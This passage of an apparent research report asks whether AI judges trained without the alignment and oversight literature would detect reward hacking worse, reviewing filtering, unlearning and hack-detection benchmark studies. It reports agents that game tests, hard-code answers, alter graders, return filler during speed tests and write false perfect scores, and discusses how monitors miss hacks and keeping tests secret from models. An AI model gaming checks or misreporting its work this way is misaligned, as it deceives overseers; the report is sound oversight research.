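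Filtering did make the models' own writing less toxic. Each model generated 25 continuations of each harmless prompt. With the strictest filter on C4, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 41.8 to 19.8 per cent.

But the same models got worse at identifying toxic text. To measure this, Longpre and colleagues trained each model further on labelled examples, then tested it on new ones from the same source. The score is the chance, in per cent, that the model rates a random toxic passage as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50.

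| Test set | C4: no filter → strictest filter | The Pile: no filter → strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (offensive stereotypes) | 91.2 → 89.4 (−1.8) | 90.7 → 88.4 (−2.3) |
| ToxiGen (subtle hostility to minorities) | 91.1 → 90.2 (−0.9) | 90.8 → 89.9 (−0.9) |
| DynaHate, round 3 (hate speech) | 89.0 → 82.1 (−6.9) | 88.7 → 85.3 (−3.4) |
| DynaHate, round 4 (hate speech) | 84.2 → 75.6 (−8.6) | 84.1 → 81.3 (−2.8) |

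The largest drop was 8.6 points, which removed a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. The model ranked about 16 per cent of pairs wrongly before filtering and about 24 per cent afterwards.

Some of the smaller drops could be chance. The researchers trained each model only once, and the two sets of scores they report for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test. But the average score fell further with every stricter cut-off on both collections, which chance would be unlikely to produce. The DynaHate drops on C4 are also several times larger than the difference between the two sets of scores.

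The loss seems to depend on which text is removed, not just how much. When Longpre and colleagues removed all the code from the Pile, 19 per cent of the data, identification did not suffer. Books make up only 7 per cent of the Pile but contain a lot of toxic language, and removing them lowered the average identification score by 1.3 per cent. The best scores on every test came from a model trained without the *least* toxic 8 per cent of C4. The researchers recommend this kind of reverse filtering to developers who want a model to identify toxic text.

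These losses also remained after 10,000 steps of training on labelled examples, so a developer who filters a base model's training data can't assume that training the model as a judge afterwards will make up for everything the filter removed.

### Adding it back

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They took a fixed amount of clean text from C4 and mixed in posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that the posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of each mixture. They trained two models of about a billion parameters on each mixture. They asked the models whether passages from ToxiGen were toxic, with four worked examples in the prompt and no further training. The models got steadily better at this as the share of 4chan text rose.

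The researchers also examined the models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. If a probe can separate toxic passages from harmless ones, the model represents the difference in a form that is easy to extract. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one trained with none. The gap was clearer among the most accurate probes, because more parts of the model had specialised in toxicity.

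Li and colleagues suggest an explanation for this. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in, so it stores many of them in overlapping directions. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction in which the model stores a concept. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and a value of 1 means that the model stores it along the same line as some other concept. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and the gap closed as the researchers added examples of them. If oversight knowledge works in the same way, an uninformed judge might store "reward hack" very close to "bug" or "shortcut" and often confuse them. Nobody has looked for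 this in a judge.

In both studies, models trained on more toxic text got better at identifying it and, without further correction, also produced more of it. This is fairly convincing because the methods differed: Longpre and colleagues removed text and then trained on labelled examples, while Li and colleagues added text and relied on a prompt. The difference may explain why filtering lowered the ToxiGen scores of Longpre's models by less than a point, while Li's models improved steadily on the same material, since training on labelled examples may have hidden part of the gap.

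Neither study suggests that a model must read a lot of toxic text to recognise any of it. Even the model trained on the most heavily filtered data ranked about three quarters of the pairs correctly on its worst test, and around 90 per cent on two of the others. But every model in both studies had read some toxic text, because the strictest filter kept everything that scored below 0.3 and C4 is not perfectly clean.

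### A model that has read little about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this report's subject, though they measured how models behave, not how they judge. They trained matched models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, they filtered the text with the blocklist described earlier and replaced the removed documents by repeating others, so that the amount of training text stayed the same.

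The models then answered 4,174 questions. Each described a situation in which an AI could take either an aligned action or a misaligned one that would help it pursue almost any goal. On questions based on articles and similar material, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. On questions based on textbooks, the figures were 40 and 22 per cent.

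These results also provide a little evidence about recognition. The researchers presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that could not tell them apart would have chosen the misaligned one about half the time. The filtered model chose the aligned action 69 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 78 per cent on the other, so it must have detected some difference between them. Ordinary ideas of honesty may have been enough. In the question about an AI that designs its successor, for example, the misaligned option openly includes making the new model *appear* aligned to evaluators, whereas an agent that cheats on a coding task is unlikely to describe its own conduct so clearly.

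The results also don't show that the filtered model recognises misalignment better than the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model may be able to identify the misaligned action but choose it anyway because its training data included many stories in which AIs do such things. To test this, a researcher would have to ask both models which action was wrong, which is possible because both are publicly available.

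Tice and colleagues call the filtered model "likely ignorant", but they inferred this from what the filter removed and did not test it. The two models' similar averages on general benchmarks can't settle the matter either. In Li and colleagues' results, the models' average on eight general benchmarks stayed at 0.51 or 0.52 whatever the share of 4chan text, even though their ability to detect toxicity changed throughout.

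Both studies also found signs that exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to correct later. When Li and colleagues prompted their models to be respectful, the toxicity score of the model trained on clean data fell from 41.4 to 32.1, while that of a model trained with 10 per cent 4chan text fell from 49.5 to 29.1. Tice and colleagues trained one of their models on extra documents about misaligned AIs, which raised its rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent. But after the usual further training to make models helpful and safe, it chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. They suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of behaviour it has already seen a lot of. Such exposure would help a judge only if it also helped the judge recognise the behaviour in others, as it seems to with toxicity.

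Adding documents in which AIs behave well improved behaviour more than filtering did. When Tice and colleagues added such documents to unfiltered data, misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent. That model had still read the ordinary discussion of misalignment, so a developer could get better behaviour without removing that discussion from the judge's training data.

### What else a filter takes out

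A judge also needs task knowledge, and a filter aimed at oversight knowledge might accidentally remove some of it. Anthropic's experiment on filtering weapons information shows where such losses tend to occur. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, with and without filtering, and tested them on both harmless and dangerous subjects. When the filter was too aggressive, performance suffered most in ordinary chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the material they wanted to remove. At the threshold they chose, the filtered model did not score significantly lower on any of the tests of harmless subjects.

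For a judge, the closest harmless subjects are software testing, debugging, experimental design and the evaluation of machine-learning models. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that a carefully tuned filter could spare most of this material. But separating it from what should be removed might be harder than it was for weapons, because a complaint about an unreliable test and an account of an agent that exploited one use many of the same words. *DETER* points out that wrongly flagged documents lead directly to the loss of useful knowledge.

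Even for weapons, a classifier that did well in testing could work poorly in use. The researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag harmful documents, and on generated test documents it did slightly better than a smaller model trained for the purpose, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94. But when they used the two together to filter training data, the resulting model did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differed from the generated ones, and that the line between harmful and harmless is hard to describe in a prompt. The line between oversight knowledge and ordinary engineering could be at least as hard to describe.

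Unlearning can do more damage, which general benchmarks may not show. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested four unlearning methods in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. For each one, they took keywords from the material the model was supposed to forget and wrote harmless questions around them. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Before unlearning, no answer got the lowest grade, but afterwards between 32 and 75 per cent did, depending on the method.

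One of the methods removed the model's knowledge of hazardous biology and barely changed its results on standard tests. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 0.585 to 0.574. Yet 46 per cent of its answers to the neighbouring questions got the lowest grade. For example, it could not answer coherently when asked how virology relates to other areas of science.

Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for more questions that made the unlearned models fail. Up to 98.7 per cent of the answers to these got the lowest grade. The search selected questions that caused failures, so the models would not necessarily fail this often on other questions. The failures were hard to repair. When the researchers trained one of the models on the questions it had failed, its answers to those questions improved, but some of the harmful content came back and a new search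 found more failures.

Filtering probably wouldn't produce such incoherent answers, because it never edits a finished model. The results matter more for a developer who uses unlearning to make an uninformed judge. A judge that had forgotten reward hacking might also give poor answers about test design, even if it scored well on a general benchmark.

### How far the comparison with toxicity holds

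The toxicity studies removed or added examples of toxic language, whereas most of the alignment literature describes misbehaviour. The equivalent experiment would have removed essays about hate speech and kept the hate speech itself. The models in those studies may have learned mostly from the examples, in which case losing descriptions would matter much less. But while a model that has seen plenty of insults doesn't need essays about them, records of agents that cheat on their tasks are probably much rarer in ordinary training data, so descriptions may be a judge's main source of knowledge about such cheating.

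A judge might also have more related material to learn from. The strictest toxicity filter removed all kinds of abuse at once, while a filter for oversight knowledge would leave in most stories about human fraud and cheating. If a judge can apply what it learns from those stories to AI agents, it would lose less than the toxicity results suggest.

They may understate the loss where a judge needs technical details. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering removed knowledge of hazardous biology effectively, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports similar success with medicine, its stand-in for dangerous capabilities. A model can learn what is insulting, however, from almost any collection of human writing. Recognising that an agent has cheated probably takes both kinds of knowledge. The general idea of cheating is as widespread as the idea of an insult, but the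 ways to tamper with a training script are more like the technical details of biology.

Studies of human lie detection give reason to doubt that reading about deception helps much in catching it. *In their own words* summarises a meta-analysis of 206 studies, in which people without training told lies from truths correctly 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. *I Told You So!* found that people who knew more of the real signs of lying were modestly better at recognising true statements but no better at recognising lies. In *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, older adults learned to recognise the signs but did not get better at detecting deceit. This evidence is quite indirect, because people in such experiments could usually judge only the speaker's words and manner, whereas an AI judge can often compare an agent's report with the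 record of what it did. *I Told You So!* suggests that checking statements against independent evidence may help more than learning the signs.

Another reason for caution is that the models in the toxicity studies had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far too few to follow a long trajectory. A larger model might learn more from the text that a filter removes. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on raw web text with models trained on cleaned versions. Very small models did better on the cleaned text. With enough training, a model with a billion parameters did best on the raw text, and the raw text overtook the cleaned versions earlier for larger models. The study filtered out low-quality text and measured how well models predict text in general, so it doesn't show whether a large judge would do worse without the alignment literature. It does suggest that filtering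 could harm a large model even if it doesn't harm a small one.

The comparison with toxicity works best where a verdict depends on what people object to. No test can settle whether a remark is offensive, and models seem to learn what people find offensive by reading many examples. Some verdicts on agents are similar, such as whether skipping an unreliable test was acceptable, and an uninformed judge could plausibly lose accuracy on these, as the filtered toxicity models did. The comparison is much less informative about false reports that a judge can check against the record.

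## How well judges that know the literature do

Several recent studies have measured how well language models detect reward hacking, and their results range from almost no errors to worse than guessing. The judges were commercial and open models whose training data presumably included a good deal about misaligned AI, so they count as informed. The more hacks such judges catch, the more an uninformed judge could lose, and the hacks they miss must have some cause other than a lack of oversight knowledge.

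### Short programs

Judges did best on *EvilGenie*, which puts a coding agent in a folder with a hard programming problem, test cases and a testing script, all of which it can edit. The judge read only the problem and the agent's final program, then classified the approach as a legitimate attempt, a hack, or a heuristic that works in some cases. The researchers tested seven judge models on 308 submissions from two commercial coding agents. On unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 made one, flagging a legitimate program because it contained an adjustable parameter.

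However, these scores rest on few hacks. The researchers found only 12 in the 308 submissions, and the hacking rates they report imply that about four of those were on unambiguous problems. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest judge, missed four. Human reviewers mainly looked at submissions that a judge or an automatic check had already flagged, so the count might not include a hack that every judge missed.

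A judge doesn't seem to need the latest research to detect hacks this simple. Anthropic released that version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2024, before any of the studies in this section appeared. The model may still have drawn on older writing about specification gaming, and the prompt listed reward hacking as a possible verdict.

Judges did less well on the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. Each judge made three or four errors on the 18 submissions for these problems. On some of these problems, an agent can hardly pass the tests without storing the answers, so people could reasonably disagree about whether storing them is cheating.

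### Coding sessions

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, gave judges more to read. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging about 26 messages each. The agent hacks in 268 of them and not in the other 249. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations using a list of 54 kinds of hack, and was told to make each hack subtle. Three software engineers checked the conversations and rejected about a fifth.

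The judges did not see the list, but their prompt defined reward hacking and gave four examples: changing or deleting tests, hard-coding outputs, manipulating the environment in which the code runs, and exploiting loopholes in how success is measured. GPT-5.2, the best judge, scored 45 per cent when it read one conversation at a time and 63 per cent when it could compare several.

The researchers sometimes describe these figures as the share of hacks detected, but they define the measure as macro F1, the average of the F1 for hacks and the F1 for sound work. On a set split as evenly as TRACE, random guessing would score about 50 per cent, and judging everything sound would score about 33. If the single conversations were split the same way, the best judge scored slightly below random guessing on them.

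The judges did see some difference between hacks and sound work. When Claude Opus 4.5 read conversations one at a time, it never flagged a sound one, but its recall was extremely poor. It seems to have set a very high bar for flagging. The same model had written the hacks, so it could produce dozens of kinds of reward hacking from a description but failed to recognise many of them as a judge.

Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from comparing conversations, scoring 34 percentage points higher when it read ten at once. Judges also described the hacks better when more of the other conversations in the group were sound. A group of conversations shows a judge what honest work looks like. That seems to have been more useful than anything the judge could recall from its training, even though the group adds nothing to what it knows about misaligned AI. Part of the gain may come from the published prompt,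 which tells the judge to compare trajectories and find the outliers. The judge can't follow that instruction when it reads only one.

Deshpande and colleagues also checked whether judges described each detected hack correctly. Judges scored between 0.6 and 0.95 on mechanical hacks, such as altered tests, and between 0 and 0.4 on hacks that depend on context or intent, such as padding code with comments or copying a solution from the web. These scores don't directly show how many hacks of each kind the judges caught. The examples in the prompt were also mostly mechanical, so judges did best on the kinds they had just read about. People who expect an uninformed judge to lose a lot predict that it will show this pattern when a developer supplies a definition, but here informed judges showed it.

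The researchers read 34 conversations for each model to see why judges missed hacks. Judges often passed a hack because the user had accepted the result or because the agent was open about its shortcut. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering. The researchers suspected that their definition was at fault and tried a more directed prompt, but the judges kept doing this.

The judges' low scores may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as a hack. TRACE counts copied blocks of code, excessive comments and unused imports as possible hacks, but many programmers would call these bad habits rather than hacks. The engineers who checked the conversations also rejected more of the examples in the subjective categories. The top three judges agreed with one another on 90.9 per cent of cases, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

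### Research runs

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on far longer records in *Aligning Autoresearch*. Their benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 trajectories of agents doing machine-learning research, and the judge has to identify exactly which commands are hacks. The median trajectory has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack.

In 41 of the trajectories, the agent hacked without anyone arranging it. For the other 128, the researchers had a model insert hacking commands into an agent's existing trajectory and change the later outputs to match. Two other models checked the results, and people decided the cases where those models disagreed. The natural hacks may be easier to find than most, because GPT-5.6 Sol picked the candidates and any hack it overlooked is missing from the benchmark.

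Claude Opus 5 was the best judge, with a precision of 69.68 per cent, a recall of 72.64 and an F1 of 64.88. The F1 is lower than both because the researchers calculated it for each trajectory and then averaged the results. Muse Wonder came second with 61.47, and the other six judges scored between 32 and 53. A judge that picked commands at random would score close to zero, so an F1 of 65 here is much better than 63 on TRACE. But Claude Opus 5 still missed more than a quarter of the hacking commands in the average trajectory. Every trajectory contains a hack, so the results don't show how often these judges would accuse an honest agent.

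Many of the hacks make sense only to someone who understands the research. One agent that had to speed up a language model's text generation returned meaningless filler during the speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. Another changed the grading program to keep the best of several training runs instead of their average. Taking the best run may be reasonable when a researcher is choosing a model to use, but here it inflated a score that was meant to describe typical performance. The HackBench paper argues that a judge needs task knowledge because deciding whether a command games the grader is a scientific judgement about the task.

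The spread between judges also suggests that reading about misalignment is not enough to make a model a good judge. GLM-5.2 scored half as high as Claude Opus 5, although both had presumably read much of the same public writing. The gap more likely comes from general ability, including the ability to keep track of a very long text. Claude Opus 5 also beat its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, by 12 points, but that comparison is less clear because the newer model may have read more recent work on reward hacking as well as being more capable.

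### Records that omit the decisive fact

Even an excellent judge can't find what the transcript doesn't record. For example, if an agent edits a stored file hoping the grading program will use it, the transcript shows the edit but may not show whether the edited file reached the grader. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried something similar in a theorem-proving task. The edit didn't affect the score, but the agent later cheated successfully in another way.

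The BenchShield system records such facts while an agent works, including which files the grader read and where the score came from. Language models then examine the parts that need interpretation. The researchers tested it on 60 tasks where the task's files alone could not show whether an agent had cheated. They planned a reference solution, an honest run and an exploit for each task, and 144 of these 180 runs were possible. BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 of them and was right on 121, or 96 per cent. If its abstentions count as failures, it was right on 84 per cent of the 144.

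For comparison, the researchers gave a model only the task, the transcript and the final score, and it was right 36 per cent of the time. Because 60 of the 144 runs were exploits, a judge that flagged nothing would have been right 58 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's verdicts from the transcript alone are too unstable to rely on.

All the models in this evaluation were Claude Opus 5, the best judge on HackBench. They had the same training, so a lack of oversight knowledge can't explain why the model did badly from the transcript and much better as part of BenchShield. The extra evidence may not explain all of the improvement either, because BenchShield also applies fixed rules and divides the questions among six auditors. The researchers chose tasks because they were hard to judge without a record of the run, so the 36 per cent is a poor guide to how a judge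 would do on ordinary transcripts.

In *BAITBENCH*, by contrast, the researchers gave the judges the decisive fact, which was each agent's score recalculated on hidden data. In the tasks that measured prediction error, the median run that judges called a hack did worse on the hidden data by 1.005, compared with 0.012 for other runs. A third judge from another company agreed with the first two on 96.4 and 93.5 per cent of 1,258 runs. This doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, but judges evidently agree more easily when a single number nearly settles the verdict.

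### Comparing the results

The studies measured different things, so their scores are not on one scale.

| Study | What the judge read | What it had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvilGenie* | The problem and the final program | Hack, heuristic or legitimate attempt | No errors on unambiguous problems for two of seven judges |
| Deshpande and colleagues (TRACE) | One conversation | Hack or not | Macro F1 of 45% for the best judge |
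| Deshpande and colleagues (TRACE) | Several conversations together | Hack or not, for each | Macro F1 of 63% for the best judge |
| Li and colleagues (HackBench) | A full research trajectory | Which commands were hacks | F1 of 64.88% for the best judge |
| Zheng and colleagues (BenchShield) | Task, transcript and score | Whether the agent cheated | 36% accuracy |

Length probably explains some of the difference between EvilGenie and HackBench. A judge can check every line of a short program, but can easily overlook one hacking command among hundreds. Reading only the end of a longer run would not solve this. BenchShield found that, in the hacked trajectories it examined, the median first attempt to cheat came 60 per cent of the way through, after the agent had done some legitimate work. HackBench also cites two 2026 studies which found that earlier benchmarks may overestimate judges because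 the benchmarks' trajectories are short and their hacks too similar.

But length can't be the whole explanation, because judges also did badly on TRACE's conversations, which are far shorter than HackBench's trajectories. What the judge could see seems to matter at least as much. The evidence for this is better than the evidence about length, because TRACE and BenchShield changed what the judge saw while using the same model, and none of the studies varied length alone.

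None of them varied task knowledge either, so its importance is inferred from the kinds of hack that judges have to recognise and from how much better the more capable judges did on HackBench.

### What agents report about their own work

None of these benchmarks gives a separate score for detecting deception, but some of the hacks involve false reports. HackBench includes agents that wrote result files with a false perfect score. BenchShield describes an agent that was supposed to run a small mathematics model and report its answers, but instead put together the results from the answer key.

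The missed hacks in TRACE suggest that judges rely too much on what people and agents say. A user who accepts a result may not have noticed the hack, and an agent that openly describes a shortcut has still taken it. Agents often describe their shortcuts. In the BAITBENCH runs that both judges called hacks, six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the problem at least 88 per cent of the time, for example by naming the shortcut or questioning the method. Such remarks are useful evidence if the judge treats them as admissions, but judges in TRACE often took the agent's openness as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had presumably read about deceptive AIs.

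In a related experiment, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* trained a small model to write short biographies of historical figures and rewarded it for including many facts. The model learned to invent facts. Penalties from the first judge did not reduce this at all. A more capable judge with a lower threshold for flagging, together with some easier biography subjects, stopped it completely.

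A judge needs to know some history to spot an invented fact about a historical figure, and a more capable model probably knows more. The researchers did not test whether this was why the second judge did better, and they found that the lower threshold was also critical. An invented fact is also not necessarily a lie, since a model may produce it without any indication that it is false. Still, the example shows that detecting a falsehood can require a lot of knowledge but none about AI misalignment.

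### Judges in training

The same study compared four judges in a coding task where the graded model could cheat by interfering with the tests. The judges' prompt described the task and reward hacking in general, but did not mention the loophole. A developer could give an uninformed judge the same kind of prompt. But all four judges received the same prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much the description helped, or whether a more detailed one would have helped more.

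Before training, the four judges were about equally accurate on a fixed set of examples. During training, the more capable judges stayed more accurate as the graded model adapted to them. After training, the model graded by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent of problems properly, compared with 12.7 per cent for the model graded by Qwen3 235B. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

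The judges also shared weaknesses. When a model had adapted to one judge enough to reduce that judge's accuracy by 43 per cent, the accuracy of the three other judges fell by 30 to 34 per cent, although the model had never trained against them. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have remained accurate. The results do support the earlier suggestion that two judges can score similarly on a fixed test and still have different effects in training.

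### What an uninformed judge could still lose

Knowing the alignment and evaluation literature is not enough to make a model a good judge. Claude Opus 4.5 missed hacks that it had written itself, and Claude Opus 5 did badly when it had only a transcript. Some hacks, however, are so easy to spot that even fairly old models catch them. These results don't show that a judge without this knowledge would do as well, because no study included one.

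A study that tests only informed judges can't show how much knowing the literature helps them. Suppose a test contains 100 hacks, and the record doesn't hold enough evidence to detect 40 of them. Any competent programmer would notice another 30, and a judge would notice the last 30 only if it had read how agents usually disguise their hacks. An informed judge would catch 60 and an uninformed one 30. If any competent programmer would instead notice all 60 detectable hacks, both judges would catch 60. The study would report a score of 60 in both cases.

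These scores limit how much a judge could lose by being trained without oversight knowledge. The loss would be small on tasks like BenchShield's if the judge saw only the transcript. On HackBench, the best judge could lose up to 65 points of F1. It is still unknown how many of those points depend on having read about reward hacking and how many depend on understanding machine-learning research.

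## Withholding less, or supplying the knowledge later

A developer could withhold only part of the oversight knowledge, or withhold it at first and supply it before the judge starts work. This view falls between the two opposing cases, which treat the knowledge as something a judge either has or lacks. On this view, how much capability the judge loses depends on what the developer withholds and when the judge gets it back. Supplying the knowledge later also carries a risk, because whatever helps the judge may also help a misaligned model evade its overseers.

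| Option | What the judge has to work with | What secrecy the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Remove only the particulars of the tests in use | General knowledge of how agents cheat and how people catch them | Every model trained on the data knows the general methods of oversight |
| Put definitions and examples in the judge's prompt | Whatever the prompt contains, for one verdict | The judge sees those details while it works |
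| Teach the subject after the model passes safety checks | Much of the literature, if the teaching succeeds | The judge knows the literature from then on |
| Keep two versions of one model | The literature, in the version that judges | One version knows what the other must not learn |

### Removing only the particulars

A narrow filter could remove only the details of tests that developers currently use, such as the wording of a staged temptation or the list of files that a monitor reads. The judge would still be trained on the named concepts and on accounts of how agents disguise their hacks. Losing the test details would hardly hurt its grading, because the developer can put the relevant ones in its prompt. However, the agents it grades would also have been trained on those accounts.

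One commenter on the broadest filtering proposal thought removing whole websites was too crude. He suggested having a language model search the training data for narrow topics, such as how developers will test AIs for deception, and the proposal's author agreed that a filter could be much more targeted. Some writers already mark their posts with a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that lets developers find and exclude them, but this only works for documents whose writers added one.

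O'Brien, Kitts, Tice and Westover got encouraging results with their narrower filter. Their models lost much of their knowledge of oversight but kept general knowledge of machine learning. However, filters often remove more than they should. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of its targets, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was a target.

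Filtering single tokens is one way to remove less. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge but keep neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained a small classifier to estimate, from the text on both sides of each token, whether the token is medical. They either masked the flagged tokens, so the model still read them but wasn't trained to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. A news report about a war could therefore lose its sentence about a disease and keep the rest.

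Masking might suit a judge better than replacement, since a judge has to understand descriptions of cheating but doesn't have to write them. The researchers note that a model might still learn something about masked tokens from seeing them in context, which would make masking worse for secrecy but perhaps better for judging.

The largest token-filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, the nearest subject, but no worse in other subjects. Setting the classifier to remove more text lowered performance in all subjects. Even a slight loss in subjects close to oversight, such as software testing, could matter to a judge.

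The researchers expect their results to extend to texts on alignment and evaluation, but they did not test this. Passages about monitoring are probably harder to pick out than medical terms.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

The best evidence on supplying knowledge in the prompt comes from biology. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of papers on the subject they had filtered out of the training data, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the remaining gap may exist because the best answers draw on both the prompt and what a model already knows.

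The small effect on other abilities, mentioned earlier, was measured with tests of general knowledge, physical common sense, reading comprehension and choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In their paper, the researchers report no degradation in unrelated abilities, but in their project summary they mention slight drops on MMLU, a broad academic test, for the stricter of their two filters. In the last stage of pretraining, that filter removed 9.36 per cent of documents and the milder one removed 4.96 per cent. The researchers also caution that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not measure. Those changes could affect its skill at judging.

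These results show that a filtered model can use a fact it is given, but a judge usually needs more than that. Each abstract contained the answer to its question, whereas a judge given a definition of reward hacking must still work out whether a particular run is a hack. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues put 16 other biology questions and their answers in the prompt, and the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. Examples of past hacks might help a judge more than those questions helped the filtered models, because hacks resemble one another in ways that separate facts about viruses do not.

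The researchers also supplied the right abstract every time. A developer with a large library of known hacks would have to choose which entries to show the judge, and choosing the right one may amount to spotting the fault. Showing the whole library avoids this choice but gives the judge many more possibilities to check.

Some safeguards would stop a developer from supplying knowledge this way. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when an unwanted subject comes up. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to their filtered models, the models had trouble answering correctly even with the abstract in the prompt. If a judge had the same safeguard against oversight knowledge, it might fail when given a definition it needed.

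### A prompt for hard-coded answers

The date function from the first section, which stored the answers for the three tested pairs of dates, shows how much the wording of a definition matters. Suppose the developer gives the judge a narrow instruction to flag the run if the program contains stored answers to the test questions. A broader instruction might be to flag the run if the program passes the tests by a method that would fail on other dates. The table shows the result of applying each instruction literally.

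| What the agent did | Narrow instruction | Broad instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Stored 31, 59 and 366 for the three tested pairs | Flags it | Flags it |
| Wrote a function that opens the test file and returns the answer it finds there | Misses it | Flags it |
| Fitted a formula that gives the right number for the three tested pairs and no others | Misses it | Flags it |
| Wrote a correct function, but reported a full test run that never took place | Misses it | Misses it |
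| Made an honest mistake about leap years that the tests do not reach | Passes it, correctly | Flags it, wrongly |

The narrow instruction covers one kind of hack but not the hacks most similar to it. The broad one covers more but also applies to an agent that merely made a mistake, and neither covers the false report. The developer could add a sentence about false reports and another about honest mistakes, but would have to think of each case first.

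A judge that understands why storing the answers is cheating could apply the narrow instruction to the test file and the fitted formula as well. The two sides disagree about whether an uninformed judge would do this. The biology results can't show which side is right, because the models only had to find answers already in the prompt.

An experiment could test whether supplying the knowledge later helps by changing only the definition, or the list of known hacks, in a judge's prompt. Such experiments are hard to find. Deshpande and colleagues came close when they tried a more directed prompt, and their judges kept making the same mistakes. But those judges already had oversight knowledge, so a lack of it probably wasn't the problem.

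### Teaching the subject after safety checks

The broadest filtering proposal included a plan for restoring the knowledge. Developers would first train a model without alignment texts and check it with whatever safety tools they had. If they were convinced it was safe, they would train it further on alignment research and monitor the process closely. They would keep the exact tests secret even from this model. The proposal was meant for research assistants, but a developer could prepare a judge in the same way.

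The model knows little about the checks when it takes them, so passing them is stronger evidence that it is safe. But the result applies only to the model as it was before the extra training. Afterwards the model knows more about how people test models, so the developer would learn less from repeating the checks. The plan therefore depends on the first checks being reliable and on the extra training not making a safe model unsafe.

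Supplying the knowledge later also depends on the model learning it well at that stage. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their filter to make models resist further training, but here that resistance is a drawback. After training on about 300 million tokens of papers on the missing biology, their filtered models answered biology questions better than before, but still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model.

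This teaching used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the 550 billion in the original training, and a developer could use far more. The researchers expect outsiders would struggle to obtain enough good material, but a developer who had kept the removed documents would not have this problem.

Supplying the knowledge later may take a lot of text. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia without its biology articles (about 137 million tokens). The model then needed about 85 million tokens of biology text to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They also cite evidence that models may learn a subject less well after pretraining than during it.

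The more thorough the filtering, the more training a model needs to recover the knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares how much medical text models with 1.8 billion parameters needed to match an unfiltered model. A document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much as a model that had unlearned medicine after training. A model trained with masked tokens needed 3 times as much, and one trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much. Larger models needed less extra training as a share of their original training, so the knowledge is relatively easier to restore in them, even when a developer wants it to stay out.

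The researchers nevertheless think that a developer could restore knowledge of a subject fairly efficiently, because filtering has most of its effect early in training. They based this on an experiment in which filtering worked much less well when it started later. The result suggests that what a model learns early is hard to remove later, but it doesn't show that a model can make up for missing text by reading it late.

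Test scores may overstate how much a model has learned from knowledge supplied later. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, the models' scores on biology questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models better at exploiting superficial clues in the questions. A judge could likewise improve on a benchmark of reward hacks without understanding them better.

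### Training a filtered model how to behave

A developer might not need to restore all the knowledge if it could train the filtered model to respond properly to the subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trained models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model with masked tokens refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

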